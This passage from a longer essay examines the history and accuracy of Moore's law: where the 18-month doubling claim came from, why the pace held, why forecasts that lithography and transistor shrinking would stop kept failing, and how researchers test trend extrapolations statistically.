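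Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in *Science* in 1977. Moore had captioned it as covering "complex integrated circuits," but Noyce described it only as circuit complexity by year of introduction, so readers could easily take it for an unbroken record of chips in general. Noyce's articles that year were also among the first to use the name "Moore's law" for a wide audience.

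### From memory chips to "18 months"

Around 1980 people usually applied Moore's law to DRAM, because memory makers packed their chips more densely than anyone else. Using DRAM also made the law easier to test, since one DRAM chip is much like another. A curve fitted to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s shows transistors per square millimeter doubling every 26 months, or growing about 37% a year. The curve accounts for 76% of the variation between the chips.

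The capacity of a whole DRAM chip grew faster, about fourfold every three years, because the chips were also getting bigger. If chip area doubles about every five years, a 26-month doubling in density becomes an 18-month doubling in capacity. Both doubling times describe the same chips, and both have been called Moore's law.

Processors held fewer transistors than memory chips, so writers often judged them by speed instead. Measured by speed, Moore's law can hold without any increase in transistors. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions a second in 1989, and an improved model ran 41 million in 1991 with the same transistor count.

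The best-known version has a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore denied ever proposing. "I said one year, and then two years," he told an interviewer. In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he traces the figure to his Intel colleague Dave House. House reasoned that transistors were doubling every two years and also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months.

Tuomi doubts this origin because people already quoted 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But if performance is proportional to the number of transistors times their speed, House's calculation requires speed to double only every six years. By Tuomi's own figures, clock speeds rose about fourfold in the decade after 1976, slightly faster than that. The weak point in House's reasoning is the assumption that doubling the transistors doubles the work done, which has never been true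 of single processors.

The error spread widely anyway. In April 2002 Intel's website attributed the 18-month figure to Moore's 1965 article. The 2001 edition of the industry's planning document defined the law as a doubling every 18 months, although its near-term processor forecasts assumed a doubling every three years. Schaller wrote in a history of the law that Moore chose 18 months in 1975.

### Did any version hold?

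Tuomi compared each popular version of Moore's law with data on Intel's processors and on computer prices, and concluded that the law "never was valid."

| Version | Popular claim | Measured doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per Intel processor | 18 or 24 months | about 22 months in the 1970s, 33 after the 80386, 54 from the Pentium to the Pentium II |
| DRAM transistors per square millimeter | 18 months | 26 months |
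| Instructions per second, Intel processors | 18 months | a little over 3 years |
| Quality-adjusted price of desktop computers | 18 months | 42 months in 1976–1989, 20 in 1989–1994, 16 in 1994–1999 |

The halving times for prices differ from Tuomi's because he miscalculated his. Prices fell by 18%, 34% and then 41% a year, which he converted to halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months. Those are the doubling times for growth at the same rates. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in 16 months. So the price version of the law was far too optimistic in the 1980s, as he says, but on this measure it came true in the late 1990s. Economists disagree about how to adjust prices for quality, though, and another estimate that Tuomi cites for 1995 to 2000 has prices falling by only 17% a year, which would halve them in about 45 months.

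How well Moore's law fits transistor counts also depends on the doubling period. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, by Intel's count, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years, the rate Moore gave in 1975, would have produced 52 million, so the actual count was about 20% below the prediction. Doubling every 18 months would have produced nearly 1.5 billion, about 35 times the actual count.

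Transistor counts grew unevenly between those two dates. In 1997 the Pentium II had only about 40% of the transistors that doubling every two years would have produced. Intel then caught up largely by moving fast memory from separate chips onto the processor. A Celeron released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million, with the added memory accounting for the difference.

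Tuomi is therefore right that no version held at its stated rate over every period, and that the law's defenders changed the measure when it suited them. The economist Arnold Kling concludes from Tuomi's data that the true doubling time was perhaps closer to three years on any definition. But "never valid" is too strong for a rule of thumb, since every measure in the table kept growing by a roughly constant factor for a decade or more at a time. It is safest to say that chips improved exponentially, at a rate that varied by a factor of two or three between measures and periods. That is regular enough for planning the next generation of products, but not for predicting the date of an event decades ahead.

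### Natural paths and useful beliefs

Some industries keep improving in one direction, which the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called a "natural trajectory." Engineers share an idea of what is feasible and worth trying, they can see the next step from each success, and the steps are profitable under a wide range of market conditions. For chips, the next step was nearly always to make the components smaller.

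Giovanni Dosi, another economist, applied the idea to semiconductors in 1984. In a passage that Schaller quotes, Dosi calls the regular doubling of components "almost a 'natural law' of the industry." In his account, the US military and space programs helped set the direction early on, and ordinary technical progress then had a momentum of its own. Customers' needs and price changes still influenced development, but within the path engineers were already following.

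In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) objected to calling technological paths "natural." In his view, a path persists partly because people believe it will. They put money and careers into its next step and neglect the alternatives, which stay undeveloped, so the original path continues to look like the only one. He complained that economists had studied the effects of Moore's law in detail but had hardly asked what caused it.

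Moore himself came to hold a similar view. In 1996 he called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the law's pace. The physicist and chip designer Carver Mead, who gave the law its name, said Moore's observation and the calculations that followed gave engineers "permission to believe" that progress could continue.

Belief can affect prices directly, as it did at Fairchild in the early 1960s. According to Tuomi, Noyce promised to sell chips for far less than they cost to make because he expected costs to fall. The low prices brought in customers, and Noyce and Moore later used the same approach at Intel.

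Belief in Moore's law cannot fully explain its pace, however. Few people had heard of it before 1977, and Moore doubted that anyone was planning around his forecast in 1975. For the first fifteen years or so, companies may have acted on a general expectation that chips would get cheaper, but they were not trying to meet a published doubling time.

### How competition enforced a schedule

A forecast can set the pace only if companies lose something by missing it. Memory makers began to face such losses around 1980, when Japanese manufacturers entered the market.

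From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government ran a research program with the country's five main electronics companies and contributed about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. The program concentrated on manufacturing methods, which suited DRAM, a standard product that customers bought mainly on price and quality. The more chips a company made, the less each one cost to make. The first company to reach the market could therefore expand production and cut prices before its rivals had anything to sell.

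The 64-kilobit generation of DRAM chips was the crucial test. Most American companies tried to build in new techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies mostly improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

When nearly all producers were American and had similar problems, a delay at a few of them could hold up a whole generation. After 1980 a company that fell behind schedule lost customers to a foreign rival with different methods. A company that tried to advance too quickly could also lose customers, because ambitious techniques took longer to get working. Competition thus gave companies a reason to keep to the expected date, which explains a steady pace better than belief alone does, though it doesn't explain why that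 pace was near two years and not four. The Technium reports that the disk-drive engineer Mark Kryder suggests this is because a company takes one or two years to design, test and launch an improvement, and engineers can usually manage a factor of two but rarely a factor of five.

### The roadmaps, and why Tuomi rejects the prophecy

In the 1990s the industry began to write down its schedule. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, published a roadmap to 2010. One of its central assumptions was that the industry would continue to follow Moore's law. The roadmap listed the line widths and other properties that manufacturers would need in each generation, and suppliers worked toward its dates.

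In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why such a document was useful. Making a chip takes many steps that depend on each other. A finer pattern is useless unless the light source, mask, light-sensitive coating and etching process are all ready for it, and these come from different companies. Fairchild and Intel had made coordination harder by cutting back on their own long-range research. They kept their researchers close to the factory, which got products out faster, and left basic research to universities, suppliers and larger companies such as IBM. With the work spread over so many organizations, they needed a common target even when they couldn't see what the others were doing.

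Mody also describes fellow historian David Brock's view that Moore's law resembles a law passed by Congress, in that the leading institutions agreed to keep it because it helped them coordinate. Anyone who doubted the target still had reason to meet it as long as competitors and suppliers were going to. The target could also change. "We changed the slope," Moore said, recalling that once companies recognized a pattern of new generations every three years, they tried to get ahead by moving to two.

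Tuomi nevertheless denies that the law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his tests, the industry never kept to any version of the law, so he argues that the law can't have been making it do so. He attributes the growth instead to new uses for chips, which people outside the industry came up with whenever chipmakers ran short of customers. In the 1970s these were the calculator and the digital watch, then larger computers, then the IBM PC in the 1980s and the Internet in the 1990s.

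Growth slowed when demand fell. Intel's processor speed ratings stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. In 1984 and 1985 the industry had far more capacity than customers needed, prices collapsed, and Intel laid off a third of its staff.

The first of these reasons is the weaker one. A forecast can influence a company that uses it as a target even if the company doesn't hit it exactly. The roadmaps also directed work on particular line widths and materials, so engineers were not aiming at the popular versions of Moore's law that Tuomi tested. Most of his data also come from before 1994. His point about demand is stronger. Suppliers can use a shared schedule to decide when to have a machine ready, but someone still has to buy the chips. Software makers helped by using up whatever speed and memory became available. Schaller cites a count by Microsoft's Nathan Myhrvold, in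 which the company's Basic language grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later. Myhrvold said that this was faster than Moore's law. It is actually slower, at one doubling every 2.9 years, but it was still enough to give customers a reason to replace their computers.

### Kelly's case that the path was there to be found

Kelly accepts that roadmaps and money affect the pace, but thinks the direction comes from the materials. His best evidence is that other technologies, like magnetic storage, improved exponentially before anyone expected them to. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing that the cost of reading DNA was falling exponentially, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for it. Since the industry's own experts didn't believe in the curve, the industry can't have been following it.

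Kelly also noticed that chips, magnetic disks, optical fiber and DNA sequencing all deal with very small things, or with information, and need little energy for each operation. Engineers can keep improving them by shrinking the parts, which fits well with Dennard scaling. Aircraft and electric motors have to move physical loads, so belief and investment have not made them twice as good every two years.

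The evidence for a fixed pace is much weaker, and Kelly supplies some of the counterexamples himself. IBM improved the density of its disk drives by about 25% a year for decades, a rate that protected its profits. When smaller rivals began to catch up, IBM decided around 1990 to aim for 60%, and by the late 1990s the rate had passed 100%. The cost of sending data over long distances halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months after deregulation. The physics did not change in either case. Because Kelly went looking for examples of exponential progress, the doubling times he found, from 8 to 30 months, are weak evidence of how common such progress is.

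His argument therefore supports a claim about the direction of progress. Once people had learned to print circuits on silicon, shrinking them was the obvious next step, and a society with different companies would probably have taken it too. But each doubling might have taken twice as long or half as long, so forty years could have brought anything from a thousandfold to a trillionfold improvement.

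### The growing effort behind each doubling

The effort that went into improving chips was never constant. In 1979 Moore reported that the cost of designing chips was doubling every two years. He assumed that the cost of each hour of work rose by 10% a year, so the hours worked must have been growing by nearly 30% a year. Kelly, by contrast, imagines that even under Soviet-style planning, scientists would have seen chips "improving exponentially as constant linear effort is applied."

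Equipment prices followed a similar course. Moore recalls that when he and Noyce founded Intel in 1968, a typical factory machine cost about $12,000. In 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed about as many wafers an hour as the old ones, but each wafer had sixteen times the area, so the price per unit of area would be about sixty times as high, before adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers could afford this because the lines on a chip had shrunk from 10 micrometers to a quarter of a micrometer, so 1,600 times as many components fit in the same area.

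Costs have kept rising. Under Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. At the end of 2023, the Dutch company ASML shipped Intel a chip-printing machine of the newest type, priced at $275 million according to The Chip Letter.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated how many researchers the industry paid for by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, keeping up the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

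A rough calculation suggests how much this supposedly self-driving trend depended on adding researchers. The period covers about 21 doublings, and an 18-fold rise spread evenly over them makes each doubling about 14% harder than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, the first doubling would have taken two years and the eleventh more than seven. There would have been ten or eleven doublings over the whole period instead of 21, and chips would have improved by a factor of one or two thousand instead of a few million. This assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast, which probably overstates what large teams achieve. If so, keeping the number of researchers constant would have slowed progress less.

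This corresponds to the case in Kurzweil's model where the exponent *a* is below 1, so growth stays exponential only if the industry keeps adding people. The industry needed the 18-fold increase even though better design software and faster computers were helping the researchers throughout these decades.

Better chips opened larger markets, and sales in those markets paid for more research and more expensive factories, which produced still better chips. In this wider sense the trend did sustain itself for decades, but it depended on customers, and individual companies could drop out. In 1985 Intel had a leading design for a one-megabit DRAM and decided not to manufacture it. Moore put the cost of the necessary factories at $400 million, and nobody in the memory business was making a profit.

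The whole industry faces the same constraint on a larger scale. Moore pointed out in 1995 that semiconductor sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025, and make up the entire world economy by the middle of the century. Sales growth had to slow before then, but the cost of each new generation was still rising exponentially. Moore had seen engineers get past one supposed technical barrier after another, and he had come to think the pace would depend on what the industry could afford.

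## Forecasts that shrinking would stop

Others besides Moore saw chipmakers pass one supposed barrier after another. Since the early 1970s, chipmaking experts have repeatedly calculated that components could not get much smaller, and most gave a number that others can check. They estimated either how finely a machine can print a pattern or how small a transistor can be and still switch. The forecasts about printing are the best documented, and nearly all of them were wrong.

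### The finest line that light can print

In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive material, the resist. Light spreads out as it passes through narrow openings, so even a perfect lens blurs the finest details. The smallest feature the machine can print is

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

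The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. It equals the sine of half the cone's angle times the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer, so in air it cannot exceed 1. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the mask design and how steadily the factory controls its process.

A wider lens prints finer lines but is harder to focus. No wafer is perfectly flat, and the image stays sharp only within a limited depth. This depth of focus is k₂ × wavelength / NA², where NA is the lens's numerical aperture and k₂ is about 0.5. Doubling the numerical aperture halves the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter.

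Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how engineers used these formulas to predict the end of optical lithography. Rebecca Henderson, a management scholar at MIT, had gathered data on every commercial development project in the field from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. In the late 1970s, she found, engineers took k₁ to be 1, and chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Together these assumptions fix the aperture, whatever the wavelength:

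0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA, so NA = 0.5 / 3 = 0.167.

The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometers, which gives a smallest feature of 436 / 0.167, or 2.6 micrometers. (Henderson calls this light the "i-line," but that name belongs to light of 365 nanometers, which would give 2.2 micrometers.) Since the aperture apparently could not be increased, only shorter wavelengths could make features smaller. Experts doubted that they could go below about 240 nanometers with ordinary light, so they put the limit at 1.4 micrometers. They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace ordinary light before 1990.

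Others predicted a slightly lower limit. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, Moore recalled that conventional wisdom had once put the optical limit at one micrometer. By then, manufacturers were printing lines a quarter of that width.

### Why the experts were wrong about 1.4 micrometers

The aperture of 0.167 was specific to one kind of machine. The leading printers of the 1970s focused light with curved mirrors, and the aperture of such a system is very hard to widen. In 1978 manufacturers introduced machines with glass lenses, which allowed much wider apertures. The Japanese optics companies Nikon and Canon entered the market in the early 1980s and improved these lenses faster than Western experts had thought possible.

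By the early 1990s, the best factories had also reduced the depth of focus they needed to the size of the smallest feature. Replacing the 3 in the equation above with a 1 raises the permitted aperture from 0.167 to 0.5. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control brought k₁ down from 1 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

The predicted limit fell with each of these changes. Larger lenses brought it to about 0.9 micrometers even with the old 436-nanometer light, and to about 0.5 micrometers with shorter wavelengths. A lower k₁ then brought it to about 0.2 micrometers. When Henderson wrote in February 1994, production machines were printing lines well under a micrometer wide. Experts were again wrongly predicting that optical lithography would reach its limit, now put at 0.20 micrometers, and be replaced within three or four years.

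Henderson argues that engineers had improved the same basic design in small steps for so long that they no longer noticed the assumptions in their calculations. They mistook the current performance of lenses, resists and factories for physical limits. Because the formula itself was correct, the limit they calculated seemed to come from physics.

She adds that the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. If X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, companies would have acted on the supposed limit and stopped improving lenses. Historians could then have used the same formula to explain the end of optical lithography.

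### The billion-dollar alternative

X-rays seemed the natural successor to light in lithography because their wavelength, about 1 nanometer in the planned machines, made blurring a minor problem. Trade magazines called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir" in 1982 and were still asking in 1989 whether it was the future of the field. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on it by 1994.

X-rays pass through ordinary masks, so engineers had to develop new mask materials. Optical machines shrink the image and can use a mask five times the size of the finished pattern, but an X-ray mask had to be the same size as the pattern, which made it fragile and hard to make accurately. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometers, but optical lithography kept improving, and by 1994 an X-ray machine had to make features of about 0.1 micrometers to be worth buying.

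SemiWiki reports a talk in which William Siegle, a veteran of the field, explained why X-ray printing failed and advised, "never underestimate the extendability of existing technology." X-ray printing needed full-size masks and a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, as its light source. Above all, he said, its backers had assumed that optical machines would never print features smaller than 0.25 micrometers.

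The Bell Labs paper *Limits of Lithography* (2001) argued that none of the proposed replacements for optical lithography had succeeded, largely because it was always cheaper to improve optical machines a little further. It also warned that further improvements might one day cost more than switching, which is roughly what eventually happened.

### Which term gave way each time

The formula shows where the later progress came from. The sizes in this table are half-pitches, or half the distance between repeated lines, and each is the smallest a machine can print in a single exposure.

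| System | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-1970s machine with mirrors | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,600 nm |
| Limit as seen in the early 1990s | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 nm |
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | 1.4 | 0.25 | 34 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm |
| EUV with a larger aperture | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 nm |

Immersion machines have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, so the aperture can exceed 1. From the late-1970s machine to the immersion machine, the smallest feature shrank 76-fold. The larger aperture contributed a factor of 8.4 and the lower k₁ a factor of 4. The shorter wavelength, which experts had considered the only practical way forward, contributed only 2.3.

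Much of the gain in k₁ came from computing. Engineers calculate how the image will blur, then distort the mask so that the blurred result has the right shape. Manufacturers used 193-nanometer light for the 45 nm to 22 nm generations, although Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that, by the usual diffraction limit, it should not have been able to make even 65-nanometer features.

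The table's lower limit of 0.25 for k₁ is firm for evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, because the mask splits the light into several beams and the lens must catch at least two of them to form an image. Chipmakers got around this by printing a layer in two or more steps, with the second set of lines between the first. Two steps reduce 34 nanometers to 17. Flagello wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that by 2016 chipmakers were using immersion machines to print features a twentieth of the wavelength, or about 10 nanometers, and that "nobody predicted this."

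### The replacement that came ten years late

Forecasters who expected optical lithography to stop also had to assume that a replacement would be ready, and they were usually wrong about both. *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit* (Resor, 2002) describes the industry's plans from four years earlier. Under those plans, optical lithography would last six more years, and a new technology would print 0.10-micrometer features. By 2002, X-rays and ion beams were no longer candidates, and manufacturers were using 248-nanometer light to print 0.13-micrometer features, which are about half the light's wavelength.

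Resor himself expected machines with 157-nanometer light to print the 45 nm generation in 2007, and thought chipmakers would probably need EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines in 2009. His doubts about the 157-nanometer machines were justified. The thin films that protected their masks from dust lasted for only a few wafers and needed to last a hundred times longer. Chipmakers never used these machines in production, because adding water to the 193-nanometer machines let them print the finer lines they needed.

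EUV did arrive, but only around 2019. Its light is so easily absorbed that it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, and for years nobody could build a bright enough source. In 2016 Flagello still called its economic value "questionable," though he worked for Nikon, which sold the competing immersion machines. McKenzie (2023) reports in Physics World that ASML had sold more than 140 EUV machines.

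EUV improved resolution by less than the change in wavelength suggests. The wavelength became 14 times shorter, but the mirrors' aperture was less than a quarter of an immersion lens's, so a single exposure printed features only about 2.6 times finer. The main attraction was that one EUV exposure could replace several immersion exposures. The engineers of the late 1970s were right that chipmakers would eventually switch to a much shorter wavelength, since 13.5 nanometers is almost in the X-ray range, but they expected the switch about thirty years too early.

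### How small a transistor can be

Better printing machines cannot remove every limit on how small a transistor can be. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, worked out several of the limits that remain for the MOS transistor. Thin zones without mobile charge surround the source and the drain. If the channel is so short that these zones meet, current flows even when the transistor is switched off. Engineers can make the zones thinner by adding more impurity atoms to the silicon, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to turn the transistor on. If the field is too strong, it destroys the insulator under the gate.

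For a 2-volt circuit, this reasoning gave a minimum channel length between 0.24 and 0.41 micrometers, depending on the transistor's function. That was about a tenth the length of the smallest transistors of the time. Hoeneisen and Mead expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of two, and noted that at the industry's growth rate at the time, it would reach the limit within a decade. They also thought the insulator had to be at least 5 nanometers thick, because electrons would tunnel through a thinner layer.

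Hoeneisen and Mead's physics held up much better than their date. When chips ran at about 2 volts, in the late 1990s, their channels were roughly 0.2 micrometers long. Manufacturers then lowered the voltage to make channels shorter still, as the calculation allowed. But Hoeneisen and Mead found that even with no voltage applied, a channel could not be shorter than about 0.02 micrometers, or 20 nanometers. Intel's last flat transistors had gates about 30 nanometers long when the company switched to fin-shaped ones in 2012. The paper covered only flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide, "as we know them today."

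The 5-nanometer limit on the insulator held up less well. By 2007, the layer was five molecules thick, according to Fox News' *Moore's Law Won't Last Forever, Says Moore*. Chipmakers then got around the limit by switching to thicker high-k insulators containing hafnium.

Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist who spent much of his career on such questions, called the limits "fragile" in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics* (1992) because researchers derived them from simple models of large, flat, uniform devices. Designers could often avoid a limit with a more complicated shape or a different pattern of impurities. He considered Hoeneisen and Mead's limit one of the few durable ones.

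Keyes was also right to doubt the transistor's rivals. A transistor restores each signal to a standard voltage, so it still works if the input is slightly off. Many proposed replacements, such as optical switches and devices based on interfering electron waves, had to be adjusted exactly, and researchers could do this for one device in a laboratory but not for millions. The National Academy of Engineering's *Robert W. Keyes* (2012) records that he judged silicon transistors the best available logic devices, and no rival has replaced them since.

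### Forecasts from the early 2000s

Laszlo Kish, a physicist at Texas A&M University, expected random electrical noise to end miniaturization. Heat makes the voltage on any small capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor of s, the signal falls by a factor of s while the noise rises by a factor of √s. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of s^1.5, or about 1.7 in a typical chip generation. Once the ratio is too low, bit errors rise steeply.

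Kish's *End of Moore's law* (2002) warned that noise could abruptly break Moore's law within six to eight years. Dumé's *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (2002) reports that he expected the limit at about 40 nanometers, while transistors at the time measured about 100. In *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?* (2005), Kish and Li wrote that Intel had already failed with its 65 nm process. But by early 2006, Intel was selling 65 nm processors with gates about 35 nanometers long.

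Kish wrongly assumed that voltages would keep falling. They had nearly stopped falling because of leakage, and at a fixed voltage the signal-to-noise ratio drops by a factor of only about 1.2 per generation. But Kish was right that chipmakers could not keep raising clock speeds while also lowering voltages.

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, calculated that any switch that uses an electron and an energy barrier must be at least about 1.5 nanometers across, a sixth of the 9-nanometer gate that the industry's roadmap projected for 2016. But a chip packed with switches of that minimum size, all running at full speed, would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimeter. The surface of the sun gives off about 6,000, and practical cooling could remove a few hundred.

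Once cooling and the energy per switching operation both reach their limits, designers can increase density only by reducing speed. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that chips were already reaching this point. They were soon proved right, when Intel canceled its fastest planned processors in 2004. According to Markov, the industry had generally expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz in the 45 nm generation, but they ran at 3 to 4.

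Their other warning, that shrinking would become very difficult at the 22 nm generation, is harder to judge. Intel reached that generation in 2012, four years ahead of the roadmap, but its gates were about three times as long as the projected 9 nanometers. Gates in current chips are still longer than 9 nanometers. In 2001 SpaceNews reported a similar figure from the electrical engineer James Meindl, who thought trillion-transistor chips would need channels of about 10 nanometers and a second gate. He added that the industry had always depended on inventions nobody could predict.

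### Moore's receding walls

Moore usually avoided naming an end date. In an interview that McKenzie quotes, given for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, Moore said that he could never see more than "the next couple of [chip] generations" before some kind of wall, and that the walls kept receding. He nevertheless predicted that the industry would be right up against its limits within a couple of generations, because atoms have a fixed size and nothing travels faster than light.

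Moore was more specific in 2007, when he told an Intel conference that he expected the law to expire in ten to fifteen years, between 2017 and 2022. Shrinking did not stop in those years, but his forecast was fairly good about the pace, because doubling was already taking longer than two years. In late 2023 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that it now took about three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*.

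Other forecasts that shrinking would stop were wrong, but features shrank much less afterward than the names of chip generations imply. Fortune (2024) points out that some experts had expected the end in 2010, when the most advanced chips were called 28 nm, and others in 2020, at 5 nm, yet Intel had since moved on to 1.8 nm. If these names were measurements, features would have shrunk about 15-fold after 2010. The distance between neighboring gates only about halved, from a little over 110 nanometers to roughly 50.

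### What went wrong in each forecast

| Who and when | Predicted limit | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | 0.24–0.41 µm channel at 2 volts, within a decade | About right, but in the late 1990s | Correct limit, wrong date |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Insulator no thinner than 5 nm | Five molecules thick by 2007, then a new material | Real limit, bypassed |
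| Lithography experts, late 1970s | Optical printing ends at 1.4 µm, before 1990 | Chipmakers passed 1.4 µm in the later 1980s with optical machines | Fixed lens size, focus and k₁ |
| Lithography experts, 1994 | Optical printing ends at 0.20 µm, by about 1998 | 0.13 µm by 2002, much finer later | Fixed k₁ and lens size |
| Industry plans, 1998 | New technology needed at 0.10 µm, about 2004 | 193 nm light printed finer features for another 15 years | Fixed k₁ and lens size |
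| Meindl, 2001 | Channels of about 10 nm | Not yet clearly passed | Still open |
| Kish, 2002 | About 40 nm, by 2008–2010 | Gates of 35 nm by 2006 | Assumed falling voltage |
| Zhirnov and colleagues, 2003 | Great difficulty at a 9 nm gate; density traded against speed | Gates still longer than 9 nm; speed stalled in 2004 | None so far |
| Moore, 2007 | Law expires 2017–2022 | Pace slowed, shrinking continued | Right about pace only |
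| Moore, 2015 | Limits within a couple of generations | Slower shrinking, new transistor shapes | Real limit, too early |

The most common mistake was to treat an adjustable number as a constant. Lens size, depth of focus and k₁ all depended on what engineers had managed so far, and thousands of people were working to improve them. Forecasters did better with quantities that nobody could adjust, but chipmakers could still avoid some of those limits by changing the design. For example, they printed a layer twice to make patterns finer than the minimum k₁ allows in one exposure, and they switched to a hafnium insulator, which worked in a thicker layer that fewer electrons could tunnel through.

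Even forecasters who correctly identified the limit tended to expect it too soon. Hoeneisen and Mead, for example, assumed that the number of components would keep doubling every year, but three years later Moore showed why it would not.

### The warnings about heat and money

Warnings about power were the most accurate. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated in 1972 that the smallest 2-volt circuits with continuous current would give off about 2,000 watts per square centimeter, while circuits that draw current only when switching would give off less than 1 watt at 10 megahertz. They named power as the main limit for continuous-current circuits, which the industry later abandoned for CMOS, a type that draws current only when switching.

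Keyes expected heat to become a problem again. One reason was that the thermal energy of electrons, equivalent to 0.026 volts at room temperature, kept voltages from falling in step with size. But he thought a cooling limit was "not imminent," because the hottest chips gave off 30 watts per square centimeter and researchers had removed more than twenty times as much in the laboratory. Twelve years later, heat ended the rise in clock speeds. Water flowing through tiny channels in the silicon can cool an experimental chip, but customers would not have bought desktop computers that needed such cooling.

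Forecasters correctly predicted that costs would rise, but often underestimated by how much. By Henderson's figures, a lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and $2 to $3 million in 1994. In 2002 Resor expected an EUV machine to cost $40 million. McKenzie puts the actual price at more than $150 million. He puts the cost of TSMC's factory for 2 nm chips at $33 billion, compared with $15 to $20 billion for a 5 nm plant. These costs have not stopped the shrinking, but McKenzie counts only four organizations still able to develop the newest generation.

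### Is one correct prediction enough?

Defenders of forecasts that shrinking would stop can argue that past failures don't matter, because components cannot be smaller than atoms, so shrinking must end and the last such forecast will be right. The Chip Letter quotes a joke about this reasoning by Intel's Mark Bohr: "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away."

The reply is correct that shrinking will end, but it doesn't help predict when. If someone had announced every year since 1972 that shrinking would stop within ten years, and it stopped in 2035, only ten of the 63 announcements would be right. Those ten would not be evidence of skill, because anyone who repeats the same prediction for long enough will eventually be right.

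A forecast that shrinking will stop by a certain date also has to be more accurate than simply extending the trend. The Bell Labs paper *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) noted that feature sizes had been shrinking by about 13% a year, and projected 0.5 micrometers in the early 1990s and 0.1 micrometers around 2000. Both projections were right to within a few years. None of the forecasts from that period that optical lithography was about to end was nearly as accurate.

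The failed forecasts are weaker evidence against the next warning than they seem, because many of them shared the same few assumptions about lenses and resists and so amount to a handful of separate mistakes. Someone who predicted every year that shrinking would continue for another ten years would also be wrong ten times if it eventually stopped. All ten errors would fall in the decade before the end, when companies would be planning factories that could no longer deliver smaller parts.

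It is more useful to ask what sets the predicted limit and whether anyone can change it. A skeptic in 1980 could have found that only one type of machine required a lens aperture of 0.167, whereas the 0.026 volts is set by room temperature.

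## Forecasts that growth would continue

Bell Labs' 1988 extrapolation of feature sizes was right to within a few years, but one good extrapolation could be luck. A fairer test is to make thousands of extrapolations by the same mechanical method, for many technologies, and count all the misses. Two groups of researchers have done this, and their results suggest roughly how far ahead to trust a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

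### Thousands of forecasts made after the fact

In a hindcast, researchers forecast using only data up to some past date, then compare the forecast with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, solar power, aluminum and beer. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of data on output and inflation-adjusted unit cost.

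Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for how costs fall. In the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Another formula, which combined elapsed time with total output, fitted past data well but predicted so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison.

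Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The choice of formula made little difference, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity, with an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

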